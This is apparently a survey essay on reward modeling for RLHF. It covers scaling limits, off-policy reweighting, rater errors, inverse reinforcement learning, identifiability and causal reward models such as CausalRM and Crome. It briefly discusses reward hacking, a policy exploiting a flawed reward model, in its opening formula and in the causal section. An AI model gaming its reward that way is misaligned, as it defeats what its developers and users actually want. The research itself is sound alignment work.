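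√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. Drift beyond about ln M brings no further gain and risks reward hacking. If ln M is the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying ln M by four, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The researchers derived the formula from a simplified model. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large reward model, and it fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root.

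The usual reply, which comes from Breiman, is to keep the predictor up to date. New ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reusing the old ones.

Their starting point is that a reward model is usually too simple to match raters everywhere, which is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the data. Such a model has to be more accurate in some places than in others. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on the starting policy's answers, and even unlimited ratings of those answers won't make it the best model for a policy that has moved on. Their method shifts the model's accuracy to where the policy is now:

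1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, collect raters' choices, and fit a reward model as usual.
2. Train the policy on that reward model for a while (100,000 sampled answers in the experiments with language models).
3. Give each old pair a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to write those two answers, and refit the reward model to the weighted pairs.
4. Continue training the policy on the refitted model, now penalizing drift from the current policy instead of the original one. Then return to step 3.

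The weight for each pair is

weight = (p_now(chosen) / p_start(chosen)) × (p_now(rejected) / p_start(rejected))

where p_now and p_start are the probabilities of an answer under the current and starting policies. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts nine times. If it is a third as likely to write each, the pair counts one-ninth. Nobody has to rate anything new.

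Refitting the reward model during training works especially well in a toy example. The policy picks points on a square, and the true reward is a bumpy landscape over it. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too few to capture all the bumps. Under standard training, the true reward rises at first and then falls as the policy moves to where the reward model is wrong. Refitting after every 200,000 samples makes the reward model accurate near the policy's new position, and the policy comes close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

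The researchers then trained language models to summarize posts and answer chat prompts. As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a reward model replaced the human raters. The table shows the share of outputs that the reward model preferred to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training (%) | With two refits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
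| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The method helped in every case, though much less on chat. The biggest gain, for the 2.8B model, is partly due to a poor baseline, since a simpler method without a separate reward model reached 64.8% with the same model.

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate test on summaries, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the old reward model and only moving the reference point of the drift penalty gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The weights were also very mild. Raw weights for long texts can be extreme and make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. The test ran each variant only once,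 so the exact split is uncertain. The toy example supports reweighting more strongly than the language results do.

Reweighting also can't supply information that the old data lack. If the policy starts writing ten-page answers and nobody has ever rated one, the data contain no relevant ratings to give more weight to. Fresh ratings would solve this problem.

### Errors in the ratings themselves

Neither reweighting nor fresh ratings can correct systematic errors by the raters. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. The weight can therefore be calculated even though nobody knows that probability, but the refitted model still relies on the same choices, including the mistaken ones. Fresh ratings from the same people are likely to contain the same kinds of mistake.

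Most of the experiments in favor of prediction could not have revealed this problem. Sun et al., Aouad et al. and Ackermann et al. each used a reward model both to label the training data and to judge the results, so the rater was right by definition, apart from any random noise the researchers added. The proof about order consistency likewise assumes that raters are right at least half the time, but in the Berlin Wall case they are right only 27% of the time if accuracy is what matters.

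Some systematic errors are easy to deal with. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because the answer they read last made a stronger impression, though stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. Developers can shuffle the order of the answers, but they can't shuffle length, because it is part of the answer. In the StackExchange experiment, voters favored longer answers. With more training, the models' reliance on length fell toward the voters' level, which a perfect predictor would match.

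The predictive side's best response is to choose better ratings to predict, such as those from experts with enough time to check dates. *WorldPM* provides some evidence that this works. Adjusting for style made little difference to its results on ratings from trained annotators with strict quality control, but a large difference on crowdsourced votes and GPT-4 labels. But deciding which raters to trust requires some idea of how ratings go wrong. Held-out accuracy can't provide it, because a model may predict careless raters just as well as careful ones.

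## The case for modeling the person who chooses

A rater's choice of answer depends on what they want, but also on what they know, how closely they read and how consistently they act. Some researchers therefore think a reward model should represent these influences separately, so that developers can train a policy on what raters want and leave out their mistakes.

In the Berlin Wall comparison, suppose the long answer's wrong date lowers its score by 3 points for raters who notice the error, and its extra history raises its score by an unknown amount for all raters. Among raters who notice the error, and among those who miss it, the chance of choosing the long answer is a logistic function of the score difference they perceive between the two answers. Since 73% of all raters chose the long answer, the value we infer for the history depends on how many raters noticed the error.

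| Raters who noticed the date | Value of the history | Long answer's true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

All five rows predict the same 73%, so more votes on this pair can't show which row is right, even though which answer is better depends on it. Votes on other pairs can help, but may not settle the question. If comparisons of answers without errors showed that the history adds 2.0 points, the 73% could still mean that a quarter of raters noticed a mistake that takes off 3 points, or that all of them noticed one that takes off only 1 point. The short answer is better in the first case and the long answer in the second.

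### Working backward from behavior

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) names this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment, so the analyst has to infer it from behavior. The paper compares this to sonar, which measures only how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires physics, including how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring a mental state from behavior likewise requires psychology, but analysts overlook this more easily because a click or a vote seems to need no interpretation.

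Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that learns what a household eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so has always kept just a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show Doritos disappearing quickly, so it orders more bags and larger ones. It predicts very accurately what the household will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. More data would improve the predictions without solving this problem.

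The same thing happens with experts. Developers usually train X-ray-reading software on radiologists' diagnoses, because a physical ground truth is rarely available. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such software that adjusts for fatigue. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working, and standard preference data doesn't include this information about raters either.

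The best evidence that proponents cite from a deployed system is an audit of Facebook's Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users and posts by white friends lower for Black users. A second audit, in India, found that Hindu users saw posts by Muslim friends much lower in their feeds. The pattern remained after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content, yet users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. The auditors found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure appeared to increase the bias. These results suggest that the algorithm had learned from quick, automatic choices that users would not have endorsed on reflection. Raters who hurry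 through comparisons may produce data with the same flaw.

Some decisions don't require inversion. Three of the same researchers had argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) that much of public policy depends on forecasts and not on causes. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Similarly, a forecast of what a pantry's owner will eat could be enough for a company that sells Doritos, but not for the owner.

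### From behavior to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, uses a person's behavior to try to infer the reward they were pursuing. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent when nobody can write one down, as with a robot that has to scramble an egg.

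An agent could also learn by imitation, copying what a person does in each situation without inferring why. But a reward can still be useful when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one trained on a reward inferred from the same kind of demonstrations developed a new crawling gait.

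Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Both fields describe a person who moves through a series of situations, takes an action in each, and cares about later consequences as well as immediate ones. The value of an action is

Q(action) = r(action) + γ × expected value of the next situation

where r is the immediate reward, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts. The chance that the person takes the action is

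P(action) = exp(Q(action)/σ) / sum of exp(Q/σ) over all available actions

where σ sets how random the choices are. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax and economists call it the multinomial logit. For a rater choosing between two finished answers, nothing comes next, so with σ at 1 the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

To estimate r, an analyst guesses a reward, predicts how a person with that reward would behave, and adjusts the reward until the prediction matches the recorded behavior as closely as possible. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

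The two fields interpret the randomness differently, although the formula gives the same probabilities either way. Economists attribute the randomness to things the person knows and the analyst doesn't. Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning treat it as error, and others as a built-in preference for varying one's actions. In the Berlin Wall case, the 27% who chose the short answer may have had good reasons under the economists' interpretation, but would simply have made a mistake if the randomness is error.

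### Forecasting a tax that nobody has tried

Economists distinguish structural models, which estimate people's preferences and beliefs, from reduced-form models, which summarize their behavior. The best-known argument for structural models is the Lucas critique (1976). Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data result from decisions people made under the rules of the time. When a government changes the rules, people decide differently and the old patterns may no longer hold. Forecasts based on those patterns are therefore least reliable when a government is considering new rules, which is when it most needs them.

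Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past data can't show what a much lower one would do. Rust and four co-authors therefore estimated a structural model of how Danes buy, keep and trade cars. They estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax, then calculated how the same drivers would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gasoline would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A reduced-form model could not have compared people's welfare under the two tax systems, because it doesn't estimate their preferences.

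A structural reward model could help in a similar way. Suppose raters miss more errors in longer answers. A model that includes this tendency would predict that ratings become less trustworthy as the policy's answers get longer, even before anyone has rated an answer of the new length. The model would still need revising because, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out, people often change their behavior according to their best guess about how a system works.

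The Danish result is a forecast, not an observed outcome. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers could check the answer. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment. The model accurately predicted how behavior changed in the treatment group, whose data they had not used. But structural models do not always predict better. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting how people bargain and how they choose under uncertainty.

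### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

An analyst who works backward from choices needs a behavioral model, an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show how much this assumption can matter. They studied people who compare two short clips of an agent at work. Almost all earlier research had assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward, a quantity called the partial return:

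P(A preferred to B) = logistic(reward in A − reward in B)

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how well the agent is acting. Their measure is regret, the amount that the agent's actions cost it compared with the best it could have done. If actions have certain outcomes,

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

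P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret in B − regret in A)

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step it takes and starts four steps from its destination. In clip A it drives two steps toward the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. It loses 2 points in both, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. The best total from the start is −4. Clip A ends two steps from the destination, where the best remaining total is −2, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Clip B ends six steps away, where the best remaining total is −6, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model therefore gives clip A a 98% chance of being chosen.

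The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another of the researchers' examples, one car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall as it swerves to avoid a crash. The first car has lost no points so far, so the partial-return model ranks it higher.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

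On choices not used for fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model had 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the clip the person chose, and the partial-return model about 54%. The regret model is better, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

The difference was clearer when the researchers used people's choices to infer the reward and then trained an agent on it. They could judge the result exactly because they had set the true reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's agent still usually scored slightly higher. The partial-return model reached these results only after the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons chosen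 to suit it. Before that, its agent did worse than one that moved at random.

One reason is that the partial-return model lacks identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one answer. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step, so it should hurry to its destination. If every step earned 2 points more, the van would gain 1 point per step and should never arrive. But this change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the partial-return model predicts the same choices for both goals. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model avoids this problem. If people do choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine which policies are optimal.

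The choice between the two models makes no difference for a chatbot's finished answers to one prompt, because the two formulas give identical probabilities when both clips start in the same place, run to the end and have outcomes that don't depend on chance. The probabilities differ when people rate part of a longer task, such as the first ten steps of an agent's work on a computer program. A rater may prefer steps that have achieved nothing yet but leave the agent in a good position to finish.

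### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The main objection to this approach is that a person's behavior is never enough to establish what they want. One reason is that there are more unknown rewards than independent choice probabilities. If a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent probabilities, since the three in each situation must add up to 100%. Analysts have to make up the difference with assumptions, such as a fixed reward for one action in each situation.

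Rawat and Rust give an example of a reward that fits a person's choices perfectly but is still wrong. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. With σ at 1, an agent that pursues this reward behaves exactly like the person. A commuter, for example, might usually turn left at a junction because the road leads to a bridge. This reward gives a high score to the left turn itself. If the bridge closes, the commuter will go another way, but an agent with this reward will turn left as often as before, because it hasn't learned that the commuter wanted to reach the bridge.

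Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take the objection further. They describe a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, that turns the reward into behavior. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behavior, so an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward.

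In Liu and colleagues' model of rater reliability, the chance that a rater chooses the long answer is logistic(k × d), where k is the rater's reliability and d is how much more they value the long answer. The choices therefore determine only the product of k and d. The chance is 73% when both are 1.0 and also when both are −1.0. In the second case, the rater prefers the other answer but tends to choose whichever they like less.

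The general proof works the same way. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces the same behavior as p combined with R. For example, a rational person who wants something acts the same in every situation as an anti-rational person who wants the opposite.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language the original and reversed programs are about equally long. Other absurd explanations are among the shortest. One gives the person no wants and a planner that outputs whatever the person does. Another awards 1 point for each thing the person does and 0 for anything else, so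 every action counts as a success.

They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation is more complex than these absurd ones because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For instance, people offer different prices for goods after considering the last digits of their social security numbers, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

More data can't help, because the proofs already assume that the observer predicts the person's behavior perfectly. A reward model with perfect held-out accuracy would have the same problem.

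The objection shows that we can't infer preferences from behavior without assumptions, but it is less damaging if we are willing to make a few. Hardly anyone believes that raters systematically choose what they dislike, and ruling this out eliminates the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The problem is harder when several assumptions are plausible. Raters may favor detailed answers because they like detail or because they mistake it for effort, and we can't tell from common sense how much each contributes.

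### How much error can the behavioral model contain?

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the assumption produces only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless under the standard assumptions. If an analyst assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. A common version of the softmax formula leaves much more room for error if the aim is only to find the best course of action. The formula still finds it as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. If the reward also has to rank all the other courses of action correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong value of σ.

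The condition about the best action can easily fail, as it does in the Berlin Wall case if accuracy matters enough.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed a year earlier that it would. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a person follows any of the three standard behavioral models with one discount factor, and an analyst assumes the same model with a different one. If actions ever affect what happens next, then for any distance below 0.5, the analyst can't guarantee that the inferred reward is that close to the true one. This holds however close the two discount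 factors are, even with unlimited data.

A distance of 0.5 is large. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, although by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees. An angle of 90 degrees would mean the rewards are unrelated, and 180 would mean they are opposite.

The proof relies on gains and losses that cancel. To someone with a discount factor of 0.95, gaining 95,000 points now and losing 100,000 at the next step is worth nothing. Adding this deal to their reward wouldn't change their behavior, so an analyst can't tell from the behavior whether the reward includes it. With a discount factor of 0.951, the same deal is worth −100 points, which outweighs everything else if the other stakes are only a point or two. An analyst who assumes a discount factor that is off by 0.001 can therefore infer a reward that fits the behavior perfectly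 but ranks policies very differently from the true one.

Skalse and Abate proved a matching result for small errors about what actions lead to. They also criticize the more reassuring theorem by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. That theorem measures error by the numerical distance between two rewards, which can be tiny even when the two rank all policies in opposite orders. It also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true.

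These results are worst cases. The theorem shows that some rewards would mislead the analyst, but not that people have such rewards, and few human goals involve huge rewards that cancel almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards, or asking about likely errors instead of the largest ones, might give milder results. The theorem also does not apply when actions have no effect on what comes next, as when a rater compares two finished answers. It matters more for developers who infer what users want from weeks of their behavior, or who collect ratings of an agent's unfinished work.

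Ratings of finished answers can still be sensitive to the behavioral model. In the table of Berlin Wall raters, when the share who noticed the date rises from 25% to 75%, the long answer goes from 1.0 points worse to 0.6 points better.

### More conditions and better psychology

One way to answer these objections is to observe people under different conditions. A commuter's reaction to a closed bridge, for instance, can show whether they liked the left turn for its own sake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that two environments are enough to determine a person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof assumes that the person chooses by the softmax formula in both.

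Developers could do something similar with raters by showing the Berlin Wall answers to a new group with the correct dates printed alongside, so that everybody notices the mistake. If nobody in the original group had noticed it, the long answer's share would fall from 73% to 12%. If a quarter had noticed, it would fall to 27%, and if half had, to 50%. If everyone had noticed, it would stay at 73%. Developers could read the long answer's true advantage directly from the new share, even without knowing how much raters penalize a wrong date. But this test assumes that printing the dates doesn't also make raters care more about them.

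Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational person behaves like the rational one under all conditions, so varying the conditions cannot rule that person out. Doing so requires an assumption about how people choose.

Analysts who know what a person wants can also infer what the person believes from their behavior. Axel Anderson and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game. They inferred what the players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves, and argued that distorted beliefs explained why the players often served less well than they could have. Similarly, a developer could plant errors in test comparisons where everyone agrees which answer should win, and count how many raters catch them. The developer could then tell which row of the table applies, provided that raters are equally careful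 the rest of the time.

Another reply is to model people's psychology more realistically. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. The rater who doesn't know when construction of the Wall began shows why a similar assumption about knowledge would fail for ratings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes methods that allow for people who are impatient in inconsistent ways or who dislike risk. Chan and colleagues tested many such models in *Human irrationality*, and Skalse and Abate report that wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models became more accurate. This suggests that partial improvements to a model can help, at least in the cases Chan and colleagues tested.

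Richer models are also harder to use. *MindZero* (2026) deals with assistants that infer a user's beliefs and goals from the user's actions. Exact inference can be infeasible in real settings because the possible mental states are unlimited, and testing each one requires working out what a person in that state would do. Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioral model from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Rawat and Rust add that little work has yet been done on inferring what people want when they reason imperfectly.

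That leaves assumptions that data can't test. Those who model the chooser reply that they at least state these assumptions, so others can dispute them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction readers that assumed a reader who stops gets a reward of exactly zero. A critic can object that some readers regret not knowing the ending, and recalculate the results with another number.

### The assumptions behind a predictive score

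Predicting ratings avoids these disputes only while developers use the score as a forecast. Once they train a policy to maximize the score, they treat it as a measure of what people want, and they need a behavioral model to justify that. Using the score unchanged amounts to assuming that raters choose what they value, apart from random noise unrelated to the content of the answers.

The score gap of 1.0 between the Berlin Wall answers is the difference between the logarithms of their choice probabilities. The reward model has therefore learned, up to a constant, the reward that Rawat and Rust give as an example of one that fits perfectly and may still be wrong. The gap equals the long answer's true advantage in the bottom row of the table, where every rater noticed the date.

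Developers of a predictive reward model also pick one explanation out of many, without saying which, so non-identifiability is not a reason to prefer that kind of model. Their choice may still be the best one available. Developers have good grounds for moving to another row if they have measured how many raters notice wrong dates. If they have only guessed, they might do better to keep the default, because a wrong correction can reverse a ranking that was right.

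## The case for finding the causes of ratings

A developer does not need a theory of the rater's mind to test whether a wrong date makes raters less likely to choose an answer. The developer can correct only the date in the long Berlin Wall answer and show the new pair to similar raters. Supporters of the causal approach want a reward model that can estimate what a rater would choose if any one feature of an answer were different.

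Statisticians write P(win | long) for how often long answers win in the data, and P(win | do(long)) for how often answers would win if someone deliberately made them long. The two can differ if, for instance, the longer answers in the data came from a better system. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that reward hacking happens because reward models learn only associations like P(win | long).

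### Comparisons as experiments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data in the terms statisticians use for drug trials. A patient in a trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, and doctors see only one of them. In preference data, the treatment is the prompt with its two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice for every comparison they could be shown, including comparisons between answers nobody has written yet, but the data contain only their choices for the comparisons they saw.

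Three conditions are enough to work out the rest. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that comparison. It would fail if, for instance, the choice also depended on which answers the rater had read just before. The second condition, no unobserved confounding, means that nothing missing from the data influences both which comparisons people see and how they choose. Positivity means that every comparison has some chance of appearing. If all three hold, then

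P(rater would choose A if shown A and B) = P(rater chose A | rater saw A and B)

and ordinary recorded votes have a causal meaning.

### When raters write their own questions

Confounding arises easily because on many platforms the person who asks a question also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and so get answers full of jargon. They also like such answers more than other people do.

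Suppose, for example, that experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time and laypeople 30% of the time, whatever the question. Experts ask 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The technical answer then wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the votes on niche questions, and 35% on everyday ones. A reward model trained on these votes without information about who is asking learns to favor technical answers to niche questions. When a patient asks about their own rare disease, the model gives the technical answer a 75% chance of winning, although laypeople choose it only 30% of the time.

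If the developer assigned questions at random to equal numbers of experts and laypeople, the technical answer would win 55% of the votes on both kinds of question. Random assignment would remove the confounding and correctly show that the kind of question makes no difference. But experts and laypeople would still disagree, and neither group would choose the technical answer 55% of the time.

The developer could instead record which raters are experts and analyze experts and non-experts separately. This works only if each group sees every kind of comparison, and often they don't. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a different set, which included attempts to provoke harmful answers, for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of these data to train a model with one shared representation of the text and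 a separate score for each goal. They also trained a second network, called an adversary, to predict the rater's goal from the shared representation, and adjusted the representation to make that prediction harder. This helped when some raters had judged the other group's prompts, but when none had, every model did little better than chance at predicting how raters would judge those prompts.

### From texts to features

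Positivity can't be satisfied for whole texts, because there are far more possible answers than anyone could collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with latent features, which are properties a model has to infer from the text, such as correctness, tone or length. A developer can then predict the choice between two new answers from past choices between answers with the same features. The features of the prompt matter too, because the best length for an answer depends on whether the prompt asks for a summary or a story.

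This approach needs two conditions of its own. Latent sufficiency requires the features to capture everything in the texts that affects the ratings. If a model has no feature for false dates, it will attribute their effect to features that correlate with them, such as length. Latent positivity requires every combination of features to have some chance of occurring, so it fails if every complete answer is also long.

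Correlations cause trouble well before they become perfect. The most informative pairs are those in which one answer is better on one feature and worse on another, because they show which feature matters more to raters. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ across the two features, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

If two qualities are uncorrelated, half of all pairs are informative in this way. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of rated answers, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63, so 28% of pairs would be informative. With a correlation of 0.9, as between length and accuracy in the regression example, only 14% would be.

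### Splitting the representation

One family of methods tries to find the causal features inside the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from a simple causal graph. The prompt and answer determine two sets of features, causal ones and non-causal ones, and in a standard reward model arrows run from both sets to the score. Their method, CausalRM, removes the arrow from the non-causal features:

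1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and produces its usual internal representation, a long list of numbers.
2. An encoder turns this into two shorter lists, 128 numbers for the causal features and 512 for the non-causal ones.
3. The reward model computes the score from the causal list alone.
4. A decoder tries to rebuild the original representation from both lists together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
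5. An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal list. Training improves the adversary, but it adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the non-causal list reveals as little as possible about the choice.

The encoder minimizes

preference loss + 0.001 × (information in causal list + information in non-causal list + rebuilding error) − 0.05 × adversary's loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The information terms are KL divergences from a fixed normal distribution, and they penalize each list for carrying more detail about the answer than necessary.

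The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and with GoalRM, an earlier method that also reshapes the representation but doesn't separate out non-causal features. "Familiar" tests resemble the training data. The policy figures are the share of math problems a policy solved after training with each reward model.

| Test | Standard (%) | GoalRM (%) | CausalRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking math solutions, familiar | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
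| Ranking math solutions, unfamiliar | 83.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Ranking chat answers, familiar | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Ranking chat answers, unfamiliar | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy's math accuracy, familiar | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Policy's math accuracy, unfamiliar | 83.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

CausalRM has the best average in every row, but the standard model ranked solutions better on MATH, one of the two familiar mathematics tests (60.2% against 58.4%). GoalRM achieved roughly four-fifths of CausalRM's improvement to the policy over the standard model, so separating causal from non-causal features may account for only a small part of that improvement.

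The researchers also planted a spurious feature by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred chat answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the models on pairs in which the phrase appeared at random. On familiar tests, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

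The loss doesn't fully explain this result. A model that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when it appeared in both answers or neither, would get 80% of the training pairs right, so the preference loss favors putting the phrase in the causal list. The adversary does too, because it pushes anything that predicts choices out of the non-causal list. No term in the loss separates a cause of the ratings from a feature that merely accompanies high ones. The limits on information may explain much of the result, since removing them lowered accuracy on the planted-phrase test from 70.6% to 46.0%, worse than guessing.

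Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features are identifiable under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments that differ in their spurious features, and the learned causal list must have the same distribution in all of them. But CausalRM's loss has no term that compares environments, so nothing in training enforces the second requirement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from ordinary preference data is still an open challenge.

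### Training on edited answers

Another family of methods changes the data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a large language model to edit answers one feature at a time. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. The language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
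2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. For example, it might change 1989 to 1990 in the short Berlin Wall answer. The better version counts as the winner.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, say one about baking bread, and label them as ties.
4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

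The ties deal with a weakness of the edits. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the edited pairs alone could teach the model to like length. Neither Berlin Wall answer is any use to somebody baking bread, so a model that still scores one of them higher must be responding to something other than how well it answers the question. For a tie, the loss is

−½ × [ln P(first preferred) + ln P(second preferred)]

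which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.0.

The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models with 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. RRM is an earlier method that treats any feature unrelated to the prompt as spurious and adds training pairs to cancel out its effect.

| RewardBench category | Standard (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
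|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Harder chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and RRM is better on both kinds of chat. In a separate test, Crome and a standard reward model each picked the best of 32 answers to the same prompts. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%, and the rest were ties.

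Some of the improvement probably comes from what the language model editing the answers already knows about what makes an answer good. In a version of the reward model that reads both answers together, using a smaller model as the editor lowered average accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2%. That was still well above the standard model's 81%, so the method doesn't depend on the strongest editor.

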